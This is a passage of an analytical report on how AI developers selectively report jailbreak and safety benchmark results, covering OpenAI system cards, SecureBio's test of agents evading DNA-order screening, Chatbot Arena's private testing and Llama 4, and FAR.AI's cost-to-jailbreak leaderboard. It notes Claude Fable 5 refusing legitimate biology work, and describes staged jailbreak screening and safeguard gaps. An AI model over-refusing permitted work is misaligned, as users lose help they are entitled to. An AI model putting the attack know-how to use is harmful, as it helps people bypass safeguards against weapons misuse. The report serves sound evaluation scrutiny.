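| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | StrongREJECT |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Static prompts and multi-turn attackers |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (update) | October 7, 2026 | Multi-turn attackers |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 26, 2026 | One undivided section |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 17, 2026 | Two sections, grouped with other safeguards |

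The table has a nine-month gap after its first row. OpenAI published at least two cards in that time, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July and an update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), in August. So 0.878 may not be the last StrongREJECT score OpenAI published.

OpenAI often explains why it retires a test. In the Astra card, it drops two prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. For the same reason, it had earlier replaced its standard tests of harmful requests with a set built around cases that its existing models handled badly. To OpenAI's credit, both changes remove flattering numbers.

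The Astra card's jailbreak section gives no such explanation for StrongREJECT. GPT-5.2 Instant's score of 0.878 is well short of perfect, so the test could still distinguish it from a better model, though saturation is possible. The static test is missing from the October update too. Astra's refusal rates on that test were high, so saturation may be the reason, but the update's card may also be shorter because it covers smaller models.

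#### The missing fourth result

The system cards report a StrongREJECT score for GPT-5.2 and refusal rates on a different test for Astra. These results can't show how much robustness improved over the year, because the requests and attacks changed along with the model. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores across cards, because its policies, judges and datasets keep changing.

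OpenAI partly solves the problem of changing tests by running older models on the new ones, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. A full comparison would need scores for both the old and new models on both the old and new tests. The new model's score on the old test is usually missing.

That result matters because a new test that developers aim at the old model's weaknesses favors the new model. The old test may have the opposite bias, because developers could have trained the old model with it in mind. If the new model wins on both tests, neither bias can easily explain its lead. If it wins only on the new one, readers have reason to be cautious about the claimed improvement.

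StrongREJECT has only 313 requests, so the cost of running it is a poor excuse for leaving this result out. The Astra card shows how such a result can be reported. OpenAI considers one of its health benchmarks close to the point where noise hides further progress, and recommends a newer version. It still reports Astra's scores on all four versions "for completeness", including one on which Astra did not improve on GPT-5.6 Sol.

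Retired tests would be less of a problem if every card listed them. OpenAI keeps a change log for the Astra card, where it reports that it corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because of a faulty setup, and that it removed a chart comparing models on another measure to avoid confusion. A similar log of changes from one card to the next would show which jailbreak tests OpenAI had dropped and why.

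#### One name for several models

Product updates make it even harder to trace a jailbreak result to a specific version of a model. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August, ChatGPT users got the new version while users of its coding tool, Codex, kept the July one. OpenAI distinguished the two in its card by month of release, but a jailbreak result labeled only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could apply to either.

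OpenAI also notes that comparison values for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch. This makes sense for telling customers whether to upgrade, but it is less helpful for checking the original claim, because an older model's score can change from card to card without any error.

Anthropic also updated its multi-turn tests, and explains in the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it did so to keep up with new threats and new behavior by attackers. This is a good reason to add tests, but it could justify almost any change. Readers would need results on both versions of the tests to tell whether the update affected how safe the model looked.

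### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can test a model before safety training, after safety training but without filters, or with all its safeguards on. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that developers should report both what a model can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards hold, including under attack. Most of the companies it examined reported only one of the two.

Either result alone can mislead. A model may give no dangerous help because it knows too little chemistry, so its safeguards remain untested and might fail in a more capable successor. Another model may know a lot of chemistry but refuse reliably. Its low ASR is reassuring while its safeguards hold, but the harm could be severe if someone finds a new jailbreak, retrains the model or steals the weights.

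The review covered seven systems from around the beginning of 2025. OpenAI reported results both with and without safeguards for o1, but had not yet published a system card for Deep Research, its research agent. Anthropic reported what low-refusal versions of Claude could do, but did not clearly define "low-refusal" or test the safeguarded model. Google and Alibaba reported only results with safeguards. Meta reported little more than a sentence saying it had not detected a meaningful benefit to malicious users, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

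One system in seven therefore had both results. Companies can report selectively even if they run every test honestly. A company can publish only its low scores on dangerous knowledge if its model is weak, or only its high refusal rate if its model is capable and has strong filters.

The FAR.AI researchers tested four models to show what the combination adds. They measured chemistry knowledge with questions harmless enough not to trigger the safeguards, then turned the questions into plainly dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied.

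| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

Comparing these models requires both compliance rates and knowledge scores. Claude, Gemini and o1 had similar compliance rates, but the knowledge scores show that someone who got past o1's safeguards would probably gain more than they would from the other two. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge scores, although GPT-4o complied far more often.

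The researchers call this a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation. They had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used the harmless questions as a stand-in. Their cut-offs for "capable" and "compliant" were arbitrary, and answering chemistry exam questions is very different from making a weapon.

#### One model in several configurations

A recent test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much a result for the full system can hide. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, early access to several variants of the model. One of SecureBio's tests asks an agent to get around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The requests were direct, without any jailbreak. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the refusal rates:

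| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards in the model or around it | 0% |
| Early variant, biology filters off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant, biology filters off | 100% |
| Three variants with production safeguards | 100% |

With production safeguards, every variant refused every request throughout the testing period. A card that gave only this figure would have shown perfect safety both before and after the model's own refusals rose from almost none to 100%. It would also have hidden a decline from the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused every request even with its filters off.

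The 2.1% somewhat exaggerates how dangerous the early variant was, because a count of refusals doesn't distinguish full compliance from a partly safe response. In some cases the variant replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and then continued the task. SecureBio considers this a partial protection, because a user could still apply the same help to harmful material.

The figure without filters still matters because a jailbreak can get past the filters, and developers may switch them off for people with trusted access, in which case protection depends on the model's own refusals. Among Anthropic's products, a result for Fable likewise doesn't necessarily apply to an organization that uses Mythos.

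The variant without safeguards scored 69.8% on the same task, close to the 72.8% of the equivalent GPT-6 Astra variant. The perfect refusal rate therefore came from the safeguards rather than a lack of ability, so it is more important that the safeguards also survive deliberate attacks.

Companies can report on capabilities without giving away dangerous details. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* proposes that they at least state whether a model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 and 3.5, and consider publishing the actual scores, as OpenAI did for o1. Publishing scores lets readers see a model approaching the threshold, but even stating whether the model exceeds it would have been an improvement for most of the seven systems.

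### Whether the gaps show selection

Suppose a developer hides all its bad safety benchmark results, which make up 20% of the total. If it also leaves out 90% of its good results, to save space or out of habit, an omitted result has only a 22% chance of being bad. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about a result from its omission, even though this developer never publishes a bad one.

If the same developer published 90% of its good results, an omitted result would have a 71% chance of being bad. Omissions are informative only when developers usually report their results. In Stanford HAI's table, 58 of 63 safety cells are empty, so a typical empty cell is very weak evidence about the missing result, and a developer could leave out a bad score without attracting much suspicion.

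The calculation also assumes that a result exists for every empty cell. The developer probably never ran many of these tests, and skipping a test is selective only if the developer expected a bad result.

Saturation is the easiest innocent explanation to test. It implies that the omitted result was very good, whereas selection implies that it was worse than the published ones. Outsiders can check which explanation fits better by running a public benchmark such as StrongREJECT on the new model, provided the old version is still available. They can't do this with a private test such as OpenAI's static prompts, so replacing public tests with private ones makes later omissions harder to investigate, whatever the motive.

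The need to keep dangerous details secret explains some omissions better than others. Publishing working jailbreaks or the exact biology prompts would help attackers and let developers train their models on the test. An overall success rate reveals much less. A breakdown by topic might show where a model is weakest, but a developer could still publish the rate for all topics combined.

Old tests sometimes no longer fit because the products have changed. A benchmark of single questions is of little use for evaluating an agent that uses tools over many steps. But the same companies' chatbots still answer single questions, and Anthropic still tests this use. The shift to agents is therefore a good reason to add tests, but a weaker reason to drop those that cover the older use.

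In the SecureBio case, the variant that refused 2.1% of requests was an early one that OpenAI replaced before release. A system card without that figure would still have described the released model accurately. But if developers can fix whatever a test reveals and report only the final score, that score will show how the model handles problems they already knew about. Problems that no one tested for will remain, so the score may overstate how well the model resists new attacks.

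Developers publish some unfavorable results. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had become slightly worse at handling single-turn harmful requests, and in its June card it reported regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI states in the GPT-6.2 card that it adjusted both models' refusals of high-risk requests after noticing that their resistance to jailbreaks had declined. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI for reporting this plainly but noted that the adjustment was only a partial remedy.

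These admissions show that companies publish some unfavorable results, but a company could still be selective about which ones. Disclosing a regression that it has already dealt with does the company little harm and makes the rest of the card more believable, while a bad result with no remedy would be much more tempting to leave out. To check for this kind of selection, outsiders would need the full list of tests that the company ran on the released model.

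## Audits of selective reporting on other AI leaderboards

Companies rarely reveal which tests they ran and left unpublished, but outsiders counted some of them on Chatbot Arena. This leaderboard ranks general-purpose models by how much people like their answers, not by how well they resist jailbreaks. It lets companies test unreleased models on its users and keep the scores private. Researchers could find these models because anyone using the site could encounter them under code names.

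### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or for a tie. The site calls each such comparison a battle. Simply averaging a model's wins would reward models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength β_i and assumes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_j-\beta_i}}$$

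Software finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and rescales them so that a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. A model should win 64% of its battles against an opponent it leads by 100 points, 57% if it leads by 50 points, and about 51% if it leads by 10.

After n votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. To allow for this uncertainty, the site sets a model's official rank at one plus the number of models that are better by a statistically clear margin, so a lead of a few points often doesn't change the ranks.

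All this assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample of how each model performs. A company that tests several models and keeps only the best result violates that assumption.

### Private models before Llama 4

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed data on about two million battles and 243 public models from 42 providers. The Arena appeared to remove private models from the data it released, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles on the site themselves from January to March 2025, about 150 a day. In these battles, they asked the unnamed models who had trained them. The Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the questions shouldn't have affected the scores.

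The researchers attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. The researchers found no private models from academic labs, and they couldn't identify the makers of 14 private models.

The attributions rely on the models' answers about their own identity, which aren't always reliable. Some of the Arena's own experimental systems, which pass prompts on to other models, gave answers identifying them as ChatGPT. Answers from another company's model built on Meta's Llama could also identify it as Llama. Seven of the 27 Meta attributions rest on four or fewer answers each, but most of the others rest on dozens. In their published reply, the organizers dispute several of the paper's numbers, but not the count of 27.

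The count isn't typical for Meta, because it covers the three months before the release of its Llama 4 models. Counts for companies that had no major release at the time may be too low.

The Arena gave companies the scores of the private models they tested, then removed the models. A company could release any of its variants, or none, and the scores of unreleased variants stayed private. Private testing was common. In *Celebrating Community Impact*, LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, counts more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

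Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's private models, so they can show that Meta had many results to choose from, but not how it chose or how much it gained by choosing.

#### The Llama 4 episode

When Llama 4 came out in April 2025, a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had openly labeled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the model they could download. The public version gave shorter answers without the lively, emoji-filled style of the ranked version.

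The organizers released more than 2,000 battles so people could compare the answers, and added the public version to the leaderboard. In a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added that Meta's interpretation of their policy didn't match what they expected of companies.

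Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes the remark as an admission of manipulation. The remark is unusually direct evidence, since outsiders can seldom establish intent. However, the quotation doesn't mention the Arena or specify which results LeCun meant.

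Using different models for different benchmarks is a separate problem from testing 27 variants and releasing the best. If Meta had released the variant that did best on the Arena, the score would at least have been for a model people could use.

### How much a company could gain

To estimate the benefit of private testing, Singh and colleagues simulated a company whose variants have an average score of 1200. They generated battles, estimated each variant's score and kept the highest. The revised paper still reports the gain inconsistently. The main text and appendix give about 50 points from 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 points from 10. The box was probably left over from an earlier version, so 50 points is the better figure.

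The size of the gain depends mainly on how much the variants really differ. In the appendix, the researchers approximate it as

$$\text{gain} \approx \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\;\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

Here σ_true is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, σ_noise is the standard error from the limited number of votes, and N is the number of variants. The last factor is too large when N is this small, so the table replaces it with c_N, the exact constant from the best-of-N calculation for benchmarks. The table also assumes 3,000 votes per variant.

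| Variants tested | Gain if all are identical | Gain if true scores have a standard deviation of 20 | Part of the second gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 12 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 10 points | 32 points | 3 points |
| 20 | 12 points | 39 points | 4 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 42 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 47 points | 4 points |

A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points. That is more than three times the value in the table, but nobody outside the companies knows the actual standard deviation.

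#### Two live experiments

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues also submitted models to the Arena from Cohere, an AI company where several of them work. They first entered two copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organizers that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them.

The intervals extend about 20 points on each side of the two scores, so each score lies inside the other's interval. If these are the usual 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the difference is 17 points, give or take 30. Two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. The result confirms that scores contain noise that could benefit a company, but the 17-point gap overstates the benefit, because keeping the better of two identical copies would gain about 6 points on average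 over submitting once.

The second experiment used two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both done well in internal tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. Their confidence intervals overlap too, but only slightly, which doesn't rule out a real difference. Under the same assumptions, the difference is 38 points, give or take 34, which just passes the conventional test for statistical significance. This is reasonable evidence that final candidates can really differ on the Arena, but one pair is too few to estimate how much they typically differ.

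The position counts exaggerate both results. Many models have similar scores, so a small change in score moves a model past several others on the list, while its official rank may stay the same because the intervals overlap.

#### The authors' interest

Eight of the paper's 13 authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary ones. Their competing interest is a reason for caution about their judgments, such as calling the practice "a new low for the AI research field". It matters less for the count of private models, because they published the models' code names and examples of their answers, and invited companies to correct mistakes.

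### The organizers' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimates that testing 50 variants would raise the best score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. It got this figure by simulating identical submissions based on real Arena data, as described in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. The best-of-N formula gives 14 points for the same case, so the two sides roughly agree on how much a company could gain from luck.

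They disagree about the remaining gain. The note argues that the critics' simulation confuses luck with real differences between variants, and that its result depends largely on the chosen spread. The organizers don't consider real differences a problem, because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". The effect of luck also shrinks as users cast new votes on the released model.

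This argument is good but incomplete. In the example with 27 variants, 38 of the 42 points are real, and people who use the released model get whatever Arena voters liked about it. But the leaderboard partly measures how many variants each company tried, because a competitor that submitted a single typical variant would rank lower even if its models were just as good on average.

A variant can also do better on the Arena without being better in general. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from the Arena. Raising that share from 0 to 70% increased the win rate against a Llama model from 23.5% to 49.9% on prompts taken from the Arena. Accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed, going from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as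 the judge, not the Arena itself. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows that models can improve on Arena-style prompts without getting better at everything.

The two sides also dispute whether the private tests were secret. Singh and colleagues call the policy undisclosed, while LMArena replies that it published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. In the same reply, LMArena promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that companies may test several variants. LMArena had therefore disclosed private testing but had not spelled out that companies could run many tests at once.

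LMArena denies favoring large companies and says that anyone could submit as many variants as LMArena had capacity for, though such a policy still favors companies that know about it. LMArena counts nine pre-release tests for Cohere from January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. However, Cohere submitted private models as part of the study and had not done so before.

Before publishing this longer reply, the organizers had defended themselves by stressing that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that this misses the main point, since a company can still test dozens of models and release only the one with the best score.

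### What the Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked the organizers to publish the scores of all tested variants permanently and to limit how many a company could test at once, perhaps to three. The Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopts neither proposal. Companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately, and the Arena still removes the models afterwards.

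When a company releases a model after testing it privately, the Arena now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. This rule is broader than the plan in the Arena's 2025 reply, which covered only companies that tested more than ten models in parallel. It addresses luck, which accounts for about 4 of the 42 points in the example, but not the advantage of choosing from 27 variants.

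Other changes make the leaderboard easier to check. An April 2026 version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, states that the ranking software is open source and that only generally available models appear on the leaderboard. The organizers have also kept a public log of changes to their methods, the *Leaderboard Changelog*, since July 2025. In one entry, they explain why they now use a language model instead of a simple rule to detect one type of error. System cards lack this kind of record when a jailbreak test disappears from one card to the next.

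The organizers had also promised to mark models they retire. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, but the official list of retired models had only 47. Leaderboard operators can therefore leave gaps in the evidence even when no company withholds a score.

### Epoch AI's search for inflated scores

A study by the research organization Epoch AI did not count hidden tests but examined whether models do suspiciously well on the benchmarks that developers choose to report (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*).

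Their method places models and benchmarks on one scale, even if no two models took all the same tests. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b controls how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The full dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, some from Epoch AI's own tests and some from outside sources.

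To look for inflated scores, the researchers called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tended to be newer and harder. That left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with ten unreported ones. They estimated every model's capability separately from each group, placing one benchmark in both groups to keep the two scales comparable. They then repeated this with different shared benchmarks.

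On average, models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. Since the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, this gap equals two to three months of progress. The researchers then divided the benchmarks into random groups to see how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 depending on the shared benchmark and averaged 0.22, so the gap was not statistically significant.

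#### What the test could have detected

Ho and colleagues don't report how large an effect their test could reliably detect, but the p-values allow a rough estimate. If chance differences follow a normal distribution, a p-value of 0.22 for a gap of 0.12 units implies a standard error of 0.10 units if the test was two-sided, or 0.16 if it was one-sided. The true gap would have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

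The ten most capable models in the study were all within about 0.2 units of each other, so even an advantage that small could move a model from tenth place to first. The test would detect an advantage of that size only a third to a half of the time.

The test also cannot detect an advantage that all models share. If every model did better on a benchmark because every developer had trained for it, the fit would assign that benchmark a lower difficulty, and the capability estimates would stay the same.

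The test could also miss selective reporting when developers favor different benchmarks. If one company reports a benchmark once, it counts as reported for all models, including those of rivals that do badly on it. Claude models did better than expected on a programming benchmark and worse than expected on an image benchmark, where Gemini models did better than expected. If each company published only results from its strong area, the effects could largely cancel out in an average over all models. Classifying the benchmarks separately for each developer would make the test more sensitive.

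One strength of the study is that its dataset can include results a developer never published, because many scores come from outsiders. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the work and employs two of the five authors, which matters because the finding clears developers. But the authors have released their code, and they describe the result cautiously, as a lack of statistically significant evidence.

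This null result is compatible with *The Leaderboard Illusion*, because Chatbot Arena isn't one of the benchmarks in the comparison, and a company could gain 40 points there without doing better on the tests Ho and colleagues examined. Their result counts against the idea that developers' choice of capability benchmarks makes models look a year or more ahead of where they are.

### From leaderboards to jailbreak tests

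On the Arena, companies choose among many models on one test. Jailbreak testing has no leaderboard of comparable importance, so a developer can instead choose among many tests for one model. The Arena organizers' best argument is that a company can release the most popular variant it finds, which benefits users. This argument is weaker for jailbreak benchmarks because attackers don't have to stick to the benchmark that makes a model look safest.

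The argument does apply when a developer tests several candidate models and releases the one that resists jailbreaks best. Users get a safer model. Such testing can be useful, as when OpenAI replaced the early GPT-6.2 Astra variant that rarely refused dangerous requests. The developer should then test the chosen model again with new attacks, for the same reason the Arena waits for new votes.

Selective reporting of attack success rates (ASRs) favors the lowest result instead of the highest, but the mathematics is the same until the rate gets close to zero. An Arena score has no upper limit, so testing another variant always offers a small chance of a higher one, but a developer that has already found a benchmark with an ASR of 0% can't get a lower rate. Unlike an ASR, the Arena also discourages over-refusal, because a model that refused every request would presumably lose most of its battles.

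The main practical difference between these leaderboards and jailbreak benchmarks is that developers can run jailbreak tests in secret. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private models because those models had to answer members of the public. If a developer runs 27 versions of a jailbreak test on its own computers, outsiders can't count them in the same way. Users also noticed that the public Llama 4 model wrote differently from the ranked one. If a system card reported the ASR of a specially prepared version, most users might not notice that the ordinary version was different, since few of them ever try to jailbreak it.

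Keeping attacks secret does make them harder to train for than the Arena's prompts, but only if someone other than the developer holds them, since a developer that wrote the attacks itself can still train on them. Companies that take part in the Arena see many of its prompts, and the same prompts often recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January.

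Researchers could adapt Epoch AI's method to jailbreaks by comparing each developer's attack success rates on the benchmarks it reports with those on the benchmarks it leaves out. Published scores are far too sparse for this, as Stanford HAI's mostly empty safety table shows. None of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's study measures resistance to jailbreaks. Someone other than the developers would first have to run the missing tests.

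## Independent tests that give every model the same conditions

Several organizations outside the big AI companies run the same safety tests on many developers' models. An early example, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), ran five benchmarks on 24 models because each developer reported its own narrow set of tests. It also noted that when outside evaluators tested new models before release, nobody else could check the results.

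In the second half of 2026, three organizations published comparisons that include jailbreaks: the nonprofit FAR.AI, the security company Gray Swan, and Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models. Developers can't remove a bad result from these comparisons. But the testers choose the attacks, the metric and the models, so they have some of the same freedom as developers.

### The cost of breaking a model

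For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, FAR.AI used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. It built 1,000 attacks by combining known jailbreak techniques at random, and an experienced tester put together 500 more by hand.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI screened the attacks in stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If the attack worked on at least half, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on at least half of those, on all 72. FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75%).

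| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 hand-picked attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The 75% threshold separates reusable attacks from lucky ones, but it also excludes an attack that works on 53 of the 72 requests, even though such an attack would be very useful to a terrorist. FAR.AI repeated the cost calculation with thresholds from 60% to 90%, and the models ranked in the same order each time.

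This test can't separate the top two models, which are tied. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because they cost too much to run at this scale, but it acknowledges that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

#### Three ways to calculate the cost

The averages of $58 and $278 appear to be simple ones, the total spent on attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. FAR.AI also has a more elaborate formula for what an attacker should expect to spend before finding the first one:

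$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\big[8 + \bar{s}\,(103-8)\big]\cdot\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot r$$

Here c̄ is the average price of one attempt, and s̄ is the average chance that an attack passes a quick screen of eight requests and goes on to a full test of 103. |V| is the number of attacks in the pool, and w_v is the chance that attack v passes both steps, so the fraction is the number of attacks an attacker should expect to try. The factor r is 1 if the successful attacks are all different, and grows if many are near-copies.

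An attacker who skips the screen and runs the full test on every attack spends much more. The last two rows below give the median over the five domains.

| Measure | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | $58 | $278 |
| Formula, with screening | $164 | $393 |
| Formula, without screening | $925 | $3,300 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that Grok and Gemini "each broke for under $300" and that costs varied more than a hundredfold. Both statements rely on the simple average, but the formula with screening puts Gemini above $300 in every domain. With screening, the gap between Grok and the two strongest models is at least 87-fold. Without screening, that gap is at least 15-fold, and the gap between Gemini and the two strongest models shrinks to about fourfold. FAR.AI rates safeguards as strong if breaking them costs more than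 $5,000, so Gemini's cyber safeguards count as moderate if the attacker screens ($581) and strong if not ($6,200).

Screening is the more realistic assumption, since an attacker has no reason to waste money. The models also rank in the same order on all three measures. The size of the gap is more attention-grabbing but much less certain.

The $14,000 figure is a lower bound that depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If no attack succeeds, the sum in the formula is close to zero and the cost would be infinite. FAR.AI therefore sets the sum to about 3, roughly the largest expected number of successes compatible with seeing none. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many attacks and all had failed, the bound would have doubled. The formula also includes the price of an attempt, so a developer that charged more for its model would seem to have better safeguards. A higher price does make attacks more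 expensive, but it isn't a property of the safeguards.

The models can also be compared without using prices, by the share of random attacks that became universal jailbreaks. It was 6.3% for Grok and 1.8% for Gemini. None of the 1,000 attacks on each of the other two models did, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.3%. Grok's share is therefore at least 20 times that of either model, and Gemini's is at least about six times.

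#### How identical the conditions were

The announcement says that FAR.AI tested the four models "under identical conditions". The report lists some differences:

- FAR.AI tested Gemini in the week of June 29 and the other three in the week of July 13.
- Claude and GPT ran at a medium reasoning level in the first round, while Gemini and Grok ran at a high one.
- The limit on response length was 128,000 tokens for Claude and GPT, 30,000 for Grok and 8,192 for Gemini.

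None of these differences is likely to explain the result. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference in reasoning worked against the two winners. The length limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of responses, and a shorter limit would, if anything, hide harmful text in Gemini's responses.

FAR.AI's judge, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, is a bigger problem because it missed 23.6% of real successes in the human-labeled sample. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score the 75% needed to count as universal. In biology, where it missed a third, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67%.

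This might help explain why none of the random attacks was a universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. It can't be the whole explanation, because the judge's misses aren't spread evenly. The judge missed 27% of successes involving explosives, which by the same reasoning should have ruled out universal jailbreaks there, yet FAR.AI found them for both Grok and Gemini. Ten hand-picked attacks also passed the threshold in biology for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in cyber, where the judge missed only 11% of successes.

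FAR.AI argues that the judge's errors don't affect the comparison between models, because the miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 are similar, at 24.7% and 23.0%. But there is no such rate for Claude or GPT, because the sample included 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, predecessors of the tested models, and none was a success under the final labels. With so few successes to miss, the judge can't have missed many, so the gap between the top and the bottom of the table is very probably real.

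### Tests that also score harmless requests

FAR.AI's measure gives no credit for answering harmless questions, so a model that blocked all chemistry and biology questions would score very well. This is a practical concern for at least one of the winners, Claude Fable 5. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August, a few weeks after the test, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The model continued to block work with more potential for misuse, such as virology and toxicology.

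The July version evidently refused a lot of legitimate work. Some of its resistance to biology jailbreaks may have come from those refusals, so the July result may not apply to the system people have used since August. Fable might have kept all of its resistance, since the removed blocks concerned harmless requests, but only a new test could confirm that.

Artificial Analysis launched the Safety Index on December 1, 2026. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, so over-refusal lowers the score (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). It uses versions of four public evaluations and a new one that tests whether models still refuse harmful requests under common jailbreak techniques. One of the public evaluations is FORTRESS, for which Scale AI had experts write more than 1,000 adversarial prompts about national security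 and public safety, each paired with a harmless counterpart.

The score is a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones. The choice of weights can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 92% and answers 95%. With equal weights, B leads by 93.5 to 89. If refusing harmful requests counts three times as much, A leads by 93.5 to 92.8. Either weighting can be reasonable, because a school and a toxicology lab would want different things from a model. A developer could still quote only the component on which its model does best.

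Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developers' own services but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters. This is a consistent way to simulate a motivated attacker, but the ranking then compares open-weight models alone with proprietary models plus any filters their developers use. An open-weight model with a lower score might have been trained to refuse just as well as a proprietary model with a higher one.

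The index covers only harms that almost everybody condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and leaves out areas like bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgment. Most of its components also don't mainly test jailbreaks. It is therefore better at showing whether a model refuses the right requests than how much effort an attacker would need to overcome those refusals.

### Break rates for chemical and biological requests

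Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's own safety tests, has 17 benchmarks, with test items that the company keeps private so that they don't end up in training data. Two of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, in a single message or over a longer conversation. The metric is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Gray Swan has tested 54 models this way, including these three from November 2026:

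| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

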